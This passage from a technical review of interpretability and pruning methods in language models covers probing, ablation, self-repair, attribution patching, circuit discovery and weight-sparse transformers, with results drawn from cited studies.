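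A component's measured importance also depends on what the loss compares the output with. Li and Janson use the original model's predictions, so any change counts as damage. If they used the correct answers instead, removing a component that causes mistakes would lower the loss, and the component would have negative importance.

### Information that the model does not use

Another common way to judge an activation is to train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier, to predict some property of the text from that activation. High accuracy shows that the activation contains information about the property, but later layers may not use it.

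In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT, a Google model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe to detect a property in the final vectors, just before the word prediction, and deleted the directions the probe relied on. They then trained new probes on what was left, deleting directions each time, until no probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

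| Property | Probe accuracy (always guessing the most common label) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy, intact | After erasing the property | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

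Elazar and colleagues found that probes could detect the start of a phrase in BERT quite well, but erasing that information did not reduce word accuracy. Erasing part of speech reduced accuracy far more than random deletion did. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much erasure reduced word accuracy. The researchers suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not at the end.

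In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before anything was erased. Erasing information about where phrases start lowered it by 0.8 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by 0.3. The effect is still small, but calling the information "unused" was evidently too strong for inputs with the word hidden.

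Many studies delete only the direction that the probe found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why this can fail to remove the information. Suppose a layer stores the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy disables the probe, but both a new probe and the model can still use the second.

Jiang trained small models on tasks such as tracking whether a string of bits has contained an odd or even number of ones. On this task and a related one, deleting one direction reduced the models' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Repeated erasure, as in amnesic probing, reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model design, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%. The small effect of deleting one direction therefore did not show that the information was unimportant. The clear exception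 was one run of Mamba, a design that does not use attention. It still solved the task after 23 directions were deleted, although a new probe's accuracy fell to 51.4%, where guessing gives 50%. This result rules out only linear decoding, because a nonlinear probe might still recover the value.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger model, Google's Gemma-2-9B. They told it to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and examined an existing probe for truth. They split the residual stream at layer 20 into features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that approximates each vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which had 16,384 directions in this case. They then ranked the features by alignment with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only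 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

Removing 16 features that ranked high on both of two longer lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The probe-only features shifted the probe's output about five times as much as the shared ones did, so the features that most affect the probe are not the ones that most affect the answer. The difference in flip rates between shared and probe-only features was smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%, when the researchers ranked features on one half of the statements and tested on the other. Jiang's warning also applies here, because subtracting a few features does not erase the information about truth. The low flip rate therefore shows only that the answers depend little on those particular directions.

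### Why effects do not add up

Even if we know every component's total effect accurately, we can't predict from those effects what happens when we remove several components at once. Two invented cases show how far the sum of the individual effects can be from the effect of removing the components together.

If the output is max(a, b) and both a and b equal 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, so each has a total effect of zero. Pruning every component with a total effect of zero would therefore remove both and reduce the output from 1 to 0.

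In the other case, one component adds +5 to a logit and another adds −5. Removing either changes the logit by 5, so each looks important, but removing both changes nothing. Here the signed effects sum correctly to zero. The mistake comes from ranking components by the size of the effect, or by a measure like KL divergence that is never negative.

Chen and colleagues describe the max case as an OR gate, since either input is enough. In an AND gate, the output needs both inputs. They also distinguish two ways of testing a component, noising and denoising. Noising runs the model on the normal prompt and replaces one component's output with its value on an altered prompt, as most ablation studies do. Denoising runs the model on the altered prompt and restores one component to its normal value. Suppose both inputs to a gate are 1 on the normal prompt and 0 on the altered prompt. For an OR gate,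 noising one input changes nothing, but denoising one raises the output from 0 to 1. For an AND gate, noising one input lowers the output from 1 to 0, but denoising one changes nothing. Chen and colleagues prove that each method alone misses part of one kind of gate, so they combine the two.

How much the two scores differ depends on the prompts. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) computed both scores for every attention head in several models. On a grammar task in GPT-2 Small, where the altered prompt differs by one word, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996. On name completion with all the names replaced, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 Medium. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the gap between the scores disappears if the computation after the component is linear over the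 range of the change. For a given amount of curvature, the upper limit on the gap grows with the distance the replacement moves the activations.

Whole groups of heads can also cancel each other's effects. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in GPT-2 Small's name-completion circuit with their values on prompts about other people lowered the logit difference by about 4.7. Doing this to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. With the circuit disabled, the other 118 heads were on balance reducing the logit difference, so disabling them too raised it.

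### Self-repair

Removing a component from a trained model also changes what the other components do. *Interpretability in the Wild* reported that removing the name mover heads from GPT-2 Small led other heads to do the same job. These "backup name movers" had little effect before the removal. Researchers now call such compensation self-repair.

Gong and colleagues measured how much the backup heads compensate for removed name movers. Removing three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the model relied on the change in the backups' outputs. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

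McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model with 32 layers, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced one layer's output at the last position with its output on other prompts, and recorded every other layer's direct effect on the top answer before and after. For most layers and prompts, the removal did less damage than losing the layer's direct effect alone would have done. They had expected at least as much damage, since a removal might also break later layers.

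Two changes in later layers explained this. When an attention layer was removed, one later attention layer often contributed more, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less when the attention layer was no longer raising it. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit.

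Chinchilla 7B shows self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Dropout, an earlier suspected cause of self-repair, therefore cannot be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may sometimes break components, which would favour models that still work without them, but they did not test this.

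Their experiment tested whole layers on one kind of prompt. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text, typically a million tokens. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

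When many of the heads in later layers were removed, the rest of the model compensated for the loss. This self-repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. For some tokens it exceeded the head's lost contribution, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with a large direct effect on the output, that effect had no clear relation to the damage from removing them.

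Part of the repair needs no response from any later head or neuron. A head that favours the right answer often points in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the final vector. The divisor shrinks with it, which enlarges all the remaining contributions. If S is the old divisor and S′ the new one, and no other component changes, the formula is

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

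Suppose the old logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda found that this mechanism compensated for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They call the figure a rough indication because the ratio often takes extreme values, and they had to cap it between 0 and 100% for each token. The effect also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the divisor.

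Much of the rest came from neurons that normally cancel part of a head's contribution. If a head adds 1 to a logit and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons usually accounted for much of this effect, but which ones varied from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

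Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the total effect on the answer. They then gradually moved these neurons from their normal value towards their value on the opposite statement, and measured how much 81 later neurons and other directions contributed at each step. The contributions of 68 of the 81 changed roughly in a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on in an emergency should stay flat at first and then jump. Of these 68, 52 were "counterweights", whose support for the right answer grows as the main signal weakens.

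Some counterweights already worked against the right answer in the intact model, so removing the main signal only reduced their opposition. On GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. This partly fits Gong and colleagues' measurements, in which backups already contributed 0.57 before any removal and responded more as more name movers were removed. But the evidence for one general explanation is still weak, because Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 directions for their links to words like "true" and "false", and their main test covers only one kind of question.

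The studies also differ on how much of the compensation comes from normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% to it. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' importance still grew about 80% as much when the divisors were fixed. The type of intervention probably explains some of the disagreement, because removing a head whose output supports the answer usually shortens the final vector, while swapping a neuron's value for its opposite doesn't necessarily do so.

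### Ranking components one at a time

Self-repair makes it hard to tell from total effects which component produced an answer, since a head can be mainly responsible for the answer and still have a small total effect. For pruning, self-repair is useful because the pruned model keeps the same backups and normalisation. The total effect under zero ablation therefore correctly measures how a single deletion changes the output on the inputs tested, but that measurement no longer holds once another deletion removes a backup.

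*CausalGate* (Nair, Regmi and Rizk, 2026) uses such a ranking to choose which blocks to skip. The study set each of the 44 attention and MLP blocks of TinyLlama-1.1B to zero in turn, measured the KL divergence of the output, and trained a stable ranking from these scores. Skipping the lowest-ranked blocks raised perplexity on WikiText from 13.6 to 16.0 with 5% of the blocks skipped, 18.5 with 10%, 67 with 20% and 1,365 with 40%. Ranking blocks by the size of their activations did much worse, with a perplexity of 81 at 10%. The blocks skipped later had higher scores to begin with, so the steep rise does not prove that the blocks were compensating for one another. But every score was measured with only one block missing, so the scores do not show the effect of removing a block from a model that has already lost several others.

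Better measurements of the intact model cannot fully solve this. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when removed alone. They instead measure each head's effect twice, with and without the name movers, and look for an increase. This method scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, compared with 0.60 for ordinary single removal, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, it requires knowing which main components to remove first. It also worked less well on other groups of heads, where its ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with directly measured repair.

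Rushing and Nanda are less worried about studies that only need to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if self-repair hides part of their effect. Errors should mostly concern borderline components, which are the ones pruning methods deal with, because they remove the least important components first.

Remeasuring all the effects after each deletion helps with redundancy. In the max example, once a is gone, b has a total effect of −1, so it is kept. Remeasuring does not help with the +5 and −5 pair, because removing either one looks harmful while the other is present, so the method never tries removing both. Finding such pairs among GPT-2 Small's 144 heads would require testing 10,296 combinations, and larger groups quickly become too numerous to test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore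 trains its pieces so that any combination of those an input does not need can be removed, including combinations chosen to do as much harm as possible.

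## Can importance be estimated without testing every component?

Measuring every total effect exactly takes one run of the model for each component on each prompt. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, treating each neuron at each position as a separate component. That is too many to test individually, so researchers usually estimate all the effects at once from derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes as an activation changes slightly. Pruning researchers have used this approximation since the 1980s, and interpretability researchers now use it too.

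### One expansion, several methods

Let L be the loss, or another measure such as the logit difference, as a function of one activation a. Replacing a with v changes it by d = v − a. A Taylor expansion estimates the effect from derivatives at the present value:

L(v) − L(a) ≈ g·d + ½·h·d²

Here g is the gradient (the first derivative) and h is the second derivative, which measures how quickly the gradient changes. A backward pass, the step that computes gradients during training, gives g for every activation at once, which is why this method saves computation.

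In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky (1988) defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. To avoid a full pass through the training data for each unit, they imagined a gate on the unit's output, set to 1 when open and 0 when closed, and took the derivative of the error with respect to the gate. This gives an estimate of −g·a, the first-order term for v = 0. In a toy network that needed only one of its four inputs, that input had a true relevance of 5.36 and an estimated relevance of 0.46. The estimate was less than a tenth of the true value, but the needed input still ranked first because the other three scored at most 0.03 in magnitude.

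Mozer and Smolensky also found that the choice of error function can reverse a ranking. The gradient of the squared error shrinks as the output approaches its target, so examples that the network has learned well add little to a unit's score. In one network, one hidden unit handled a general rule that covered 15 of 16 cases, and another handled the single exception. With squared error, the rule unit scored lower than the exception unit, at 0.029 against 0.033. With absolute error, it scored higher, at 1.49 against 0.17.

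In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989) applied the expansion to weights instead of activations. They assumed that training had reached a minimum of the loss, where the first-order term is zero, and they ignored all terms above second order and interactions between weights. This leaves a score of ½·h·u² for a weight u, where h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to u. Computing h for every weight takes about as much work as computing the gradient. In a digit-recognition network with 2,578 parameters, the summed scores predicted the rise in loss well until about 30% of the parameters were removed. Beyond that, the ignored interactions became too large, as did the higher-order terms for the larger weights. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork (1992) included the interactions and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes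 the wrong weights. But their method needs a matrix of second derivatives for every pair of weights, which has about 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights.

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) brought back the first-order term, g·a, in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. They noted that in a trained network g·a averages about zero over many examples, even though it isn't zero on each one. Values of +0.3 on one image and −0.3 on another average to 0, but their average absolute value is 0.3. They therefore scored components by the average absolute value of g·a, a method known as Taylor pruning.

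To test the scores, Molchanov and colleagues removed each of the 4,224 feature maps (filter outputs) of an image-recognition network in turn, then compared the ranking by effect of removal with the ranking from each score. Within layers, the rank correlation was 0.73 for the first-order score, 0.59 for Optimal Brain Damage and 0.27 for the size of the weights. Across layers, the correlation for the raw first-order scores was only 0.14, but rescaling them within each layer raised it to 0.73. In another network, trained on the large ImageNet collection, however, Optimal Brain Damage had a higher correlation across layers than the first-order score, 0.72 compared with 0.55.

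Attribution patching, the version that interpretability researchers use, estimates the effect of replacing the activation a with its value a′ on an altered prompt as g·(a′ − a). Kramár and colleagues credit the expansion partly to the pruning literature, including Molchanov and colleagues. The two methods differ only in whether they take absolute values and in what they substitute for the component.

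| Method | Score | Cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exact removal or patching | L(v) − L(a) | One forward pass per component |
| Taylor pruning | Size of g·a | One forward and one backward pass |
| Attribution patching | g·(a′ − a) | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
| Optimal Brain Damage | ½·h·u² | One forward pass and about two backward passes |

### Where the gradient misleads

Suppose the output is f = min(a, 1) and a equals 2. A small change in a doesn't change the output, so the first and second derivatives are both 0, and both terms of the expansion give an effect of zero. But setting a to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

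Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the gradient over the whole path between the old value and the new one:

estimate = d × average of g at m points between a and v

In the example, the gradient is 1 when a is below 1 and 0 when a is above 1, so its average between 0 and 2 is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct size of 1. Averaging the gradient at four evenly spaced points (0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75) gives the same result. But the method only improves the estimate for removing one component, so two components that can each compensate for the loss of the other both still score zero.

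Following a separate path for each component would take a lot of compute. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced a faster version for connections between components, which gradually changes the input vectors from those of the altered prompt to those of the normal one. This scores all components together, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains. With m steps, it takes about m times as long as attribution patching, according to *MINAR* (2026).

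Flat regions like the one in the example are common in attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens and puts 99.97% on the first, because that token's attention score is higher by 8. If the altered prompt changes the difference to −8, the first token's weight falls by 99.9 percentage points, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a fall of about half a point. Kramár and colleagues found many such errors in Pythia-12B. They correct them by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model, which adds less computation than two forward passes.

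Kramár and colleagues found a second kind of error, which arises when a component's direct effect nearly cancels its effect through later layers. If the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10% gives −0.99, which shrinks the estimated total to 0.01. To catch these cases, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the sizes of the results. This helped less when they averaged scores over many prompts, because the errors depended heavily on the prompt.

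Both errors make important components look unimportant. Interpretability researchers usually check a ranking by patching the highest-scoring components exactly, but this only catches scores that are too high. Pruning deletes the lowest-scoring components, so it does damage when an important component's score is too low. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random subsets of the low-scoring components together, which gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect the ranking missed.

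Attribution patching fails completely with one popular measure, the KL divergence from the intact model. This divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient is zero for every component. Le Cun and colleagues assumed the same situation for a fully trained network, where only the second-order term is left. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided the problem by using measures such as the logit difference. Protecting the whole output distribution therefore requires second derivatives, gradients taken further along the path from the intact to the altered activations, or actually removing each component.

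### How close are the estimates?

Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching with exact patching for every connection in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27), and the best-fit line had a slope of 0.531. They concluded that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two. The slope doesn't show this, because scatter alone would lower it. With an R² of 0.27, two sets of scores with equal spread would give a slope of about 0.52. However, they also traced some of the largest errors individually, and those were overestimates.

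Despite the weak fit, attribution patching recovered hand-found circuits better than an automated search with exact patching did on two of three tasks. But matching a known circuit is a poor test of whether the selected parts can do the task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* found that the smallest attribution-patching circuit containing at least 90% of the hand-found name-completion components in GPT-2 Small had a faithfulness of 0%. On subject-verb agreement, an attribution-patching circuit of about 250 connections overlapped heavily with the exact-patching circuit but performed much worse, probably because it lacked one crucial connection into the first MLP. The circuit from integrated gradients overlapped less with the exact-patching circuit but performed well.

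Zhang and Wang measured the errors in larger models and tried adding the second-order term (*When Attribution Patching Lies*, 2026). They also split the change into five steps, recomputing both terms at each step. The percentages below are average errors for the five components with the largest true effects, relative to the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With second-order term | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
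|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too expensive |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Too expensive |

The second-order term usually helps, but for Pythia-410M it overshoots badly unless the change is split into steps. On factual prompts, every method still has large errors. An exact average along the path would have no error, but two different methods both level off at about 41% error for Gemma-2-2B, so finer steps may not remove the remaining error.

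According to Zhang and Wang, most of the error comes from how later layers respond, and very little from the component's own nonlinearity. Correcting only for a neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%. They take this as evidence that fixes like the one for attention are incomplete, though they did not directly compare their method with that fix. In GPT-2, one head that helps detect repeated names ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Adding the second-order term moved it up to 12th.

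Unlike the plain gradient, the correction has to be computed separately for each component, which takes one forward pass and two backward passes. Measuring a component's effect exactly by patching it takes one forward pass, so by this count the corrected estimate requires more computation than the true value.

It may make more sense to use the extra computation for exact measurements. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer of Gemma-2-9B. They sampled some of these from across the whole range of scores and used the typical error in that sample to correct the scores of all the unmeasured neurons. This lowered the average error by 17 to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on the highest-scoring neurons alone. Estimating the typical error from the highest-scoring neurons instead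 made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

Corrections learned on some prompts can also carry over to others. For attention heads on factual prompts, they reduced the error in each head's average effect by 75 to 79%. On name completion in Qwen2.5-7B, they increased this error by 52%, probably because the calibration measurements over-represented heads with large scores. *RelP* (2025) instead replaces the gradient with coefficients from an older attribution technique, and uses about as much compute as attribution patching.

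### Which tokens should the score cover?

Even exact measurements can mislead if they measure the wrong thing. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using four models that write out their reasoning before answering. Two, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, had learned to reason by distillation from DeepSeek's R1. The other two were ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes.

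Mishra scored each attention head by how much mean-ablating it increased the loss on a chosen set of tokens, averaged over 128 correct solutions. One ranking used the final-answer tokens and another used the reasoning tokens. Mishra then deleted the lowest-ranked heads until accuracy had fallen to about half even with the better ranking, which was the one based on reasoning tokens. The last two columns show how many more percentage points of accuracy the answer-token ranking lost.

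| Model | Accuracy before pruning | Heads deleted | Extra loss from scoring answer tokens | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled, 1.5B | 63.0% | 40 of 336 | 27.6 points | 18.8 to 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 74.0% | 44 of 336 | 32.2 points | 26.4 to 38.6 |
| R1-distilled, 7B | 71.2% | 118 of 784 | −1.1 points | −18.6 to 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 91.2% | 118 of 784 | 20.5 points | −7.4 to 38.4 |

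On the smaller models, the answer-token ranking did worse in all five repetitions, each with a new calibration sample. The 7B models had only three repetitions, and on the distilled one the ranking did worse in some and better in others, so the effect at that size is unresolved. Choosing heads by the size of their weights did very badly in all four models, leaving the distilled 1.5B model with an accuracy of about 1%.

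Mishra's explanation is that answer tokens carry almost no signal. The reasoning normally ends by stating the answer, so repeating it is easy, and the loss on those tokens was between 0.00009 and 0.0036. In the distilled models, a single head accounted for at least 96% of the total importance, which left the ranking of the other heads nearly arbitrary. Mishra had predicted that models with more concentrated scores would suffer more, but the four results did not support this.

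A control experiment suggests that the lack of signal is not the whole explanation. When Mishra scored answer tokens with the reasoning removed from the prompt, the loss was 1.2 to 1.7 higher, which provided ample signal. Pruning by these scores was just as harmful on the small models, with results 27.6 and 35.9 points lower than when the reasoning was scored. Predicting an answer apparently depends on different heads from writing the reasoning, and the pruned model has to write the reasoning itself. The scored tokens should therefore include the text that the model will have to generate.

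Mishra also recommends judging the pruned model by accuracy instead of perplexity. On both 7B models, the answer-token ranking gave a slightly lower loss on reasoning text, even though the ordinary Qwen model appeared to be less accurate with it. But the abstract's claim that perplexity barely moved doesn't hold for the distilled 1.5B model, where the loss was 3.18 higher with the answer-token ranking, making the perplexity about 24 times as high.

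### How small can the units be?

Mishra next ablated MLP neurons in the distilled 1.5B model, which has 250,880 of them. Ablating one neuron changed the loss by a median of 0.000024. A dummy change no larger than rounding error changed it by 0.0001, so most single-neuron effects were too small to measure.

To see whether larger groups gave stable results, Mishra computed the rankings separately on two halves of the calibration sample:

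| Neurons per group | Rank correlation between the halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

For groups of more than 100 neurons, the correlation stayed above 0.8. This threshold comes from one model and one kind of problem, so other models may need larger or smaller groups. Mishra could rank attention heads individually because they are much larger than neurons.

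Adding up single-neuron scores does not reliably estimate the effect of removing a group of neurons. The sum of the individual effects on loss was negative for all 50 groups of 100 neurons, but removing the whole group increased the loss in 45 of them. Mishra concludes that the individual effects cancel. Random noise alone would not make all 50 sums negative, but a small bias shared by all the single-neuron measurements could, so cancellation may not be the only cause.

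Attribution patching's ranking of neurons had a correlation of 0.65 with true ablation, below the standard Mishra had set, so the paper reports neuron results only for groups.

### Checking on a second sample

Splitting the calibration sample also helps to show whether two rankings differ by more than the variation between samples. Mishra tried to isolate heads that matter specifically for reasoning by subtracting each head's importance on other text. The new ranking differed from the ordinary one no more than the new rankings from the two halves of the data differed from each other. In a direct test on neurons, ordinary importance was the better guide to which ones to protect for reasoning. Removing the top 1% by ordinary importance raised the loss on reasoning tokens by 0.70, compared with 0.42 for the top 1% by "reasoning-specific" importance.

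A ranking can be stable and still be a bad guide to pruning. In each distilled model, the same head came first in the answer-token ranking on all five calibration samples, but pruning by that ranking made the 1.5B model's accuracy collapse. Repeating the measurement on new text can reveal noise, but not whether the measurement was a good choice for pruning. Researchers can check that only by deleting the selected components together, with the same method they plan to use for pruning, and testing the model on new problems. Mishra's scores, for example, came from replacing heads' outputs with their averages, but the pruning set those outputs to zero.

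## Do the parts that survive pruning show what the model needs?

Interpretability researchers also delete parts of a model, but they do it to explain how the model works. In circuit discovery, they pick one behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right mark, and look for the fewest components that still produce it when they ablate everything else. The remaining components form a circuit, which a person can study if it has only a dozen neurons.

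If a circuit showed how the model produces an answer, it would also show which parts pruning has to protect. Researchers usually check whether a circuit is sufficient, meaning it performs the task alone, and necessary, meaning the rest of the model fails at the task without it. But a circuit can pass both tests without being faithful, because it may reach the right answers differently from the intact model.

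### Removing edges one by one or all together

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which treats a model as a graph whose nodes are mostly attention heads and MLPs. An edge connects each node to every later node that can receive its output.

ACDC is the automated search that Syed and colleagues compared with attribution patching. It works backwards from the output, replacing each edge's value with the value from an altered prompt and measuring the KL divergence from the intact model. If the divergence rises by less than a set threshold, ACDC leaves the edge out. Otherwise it restores the edge. Earlier deletions stay in place during each test, so when two components can stand in for each other, ACDC keeps at least one, though which one depends on the order of the tests. It also keeps both of two components whose effects cancel, because it tests them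 one at a time.

Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues published in 2024, gives each edge a mask, a number that sets the mix of the edge's normal value and its value from the altered prompt. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together, with a penalty for every edge kept, and a final step rounds them to zero or one. This search can remove a pair of edges whose effects cancel. But it can also remove components that matter to the intact model, if the errors from removing them happen to cancel on the test prompts.

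### Training models to have small circuits

Learned masks can also select single neurons, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) report in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the circuits left in ordinary models are too large to understand. They therefore trained sparse models instead, using small transformers and Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept during the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many neurons.

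They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Their search for a circuit works as follows:

1. The nodes are as small as possible. Each is a single neuron, a single entry of an attention head's query, key or value, or a single entry that a block reads from or writes to the residual stream.
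2. Every node has a trainable number. If the number is positive, the node stays. Otherwise its activation is fixed at its average over the training text, on every prompt and at every position.
3. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the method substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve.
4. A final step finds the number of nodes at which the task loss reaches a target, normally 0.15. This corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

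Gao and colleagues ran this search 256 times for each model and task to find good settings. The pruned models were often badly calibrated, so the researchers also rescaled and shifted the final logits. They write that it is unclear whether this step is principled in general.

They then compared a sparse model with a dense one (an ordinary model whose weights are nearly all nonzero) that predicted code equally well. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges. Learned masks also found much smaller circuits than a gradient-based importance score did.

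The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which raises the logit of the matching closing mark. The two neurons and the head's key and value entries have 41 edges to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. A researcher might be able to find this circuit from the weights alone, without choosing a task first.

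Fixing every other node at its average keeps the task loss low, so the circuits are sufficient. To test necessity, the researchers ablated only the circuit, and performance on the tasks became much worse. This shows that the circuit's nodes matter to the model, but the other nodes may matter too, because the effects of removing them all together may cancel out.

Better evidence comes from a circuit for closing flat lists with one square bracket and nested lists with two. This circuit detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Each bracket counts for less in an average over a longer text, so the circuit should fail on long nested lists, and the unpruned model did fail on them. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when a comment before the list contained unmatched opening brackets. Dense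 models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. The circuit could therefore be used to predict errors that the intact model makes on new inputs, which is something that tests of sufficiency and necessity on the original task do not check. However, the researchers chose which circuits to study closely based on how simple they looked, and they removed and rescaled some nodes in this one by hand.

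Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is a weak test of faithfulness. A stricter standard, causal scrubbing, requires a circuit to still work when any supposedly irrelevant node is given its value from any other text. In early experiments, their circuits had much more difficulty meeting this standard. Counterfactual replacement, which swaps activations between paired prompts, was easier to satisfy but missed parts of the computation. For example, in a task about the type of a variable, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the swap never disturbs the nodes that copy the name.

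One defence of mean ablation is that an unnatural activation should harm performance much more often than it helps. That seems right for a deletion chosen at random, but the search tries many combinations of deletions and keeps those with the lowest loss, so it can find the rare ones that help.

Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, so building a leading model this way is impractical. Gao and colleagues therefore tried coupling a sparse model to an existing dense one, with trained maps that translate activations between them. When they changed a node in the sparse model that encoded the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. They tested two such changes, and the second had a weaker effect.

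### Small circuits that do not match the model

The worry about helpful deletions was justified, at least in smaller models. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer transformers on short stories, repeated the circuit search on three language tasks, and mostly reproduced the main result. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two tasks, and two of them did on the third, by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable.

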